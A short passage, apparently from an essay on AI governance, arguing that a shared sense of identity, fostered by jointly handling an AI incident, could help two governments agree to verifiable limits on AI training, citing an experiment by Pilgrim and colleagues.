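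A limit on training that both governments could verify would be a harder test, because each would have to give something up. A sense of common identity could make people more willing to accept the sacrifice and more likely to expect the other side to keep its word. The dialogue might help to create that identity. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, players identified more with the whole group after meeting a target together, so an AI incident that the two countries handled well could make the next agreement easier.
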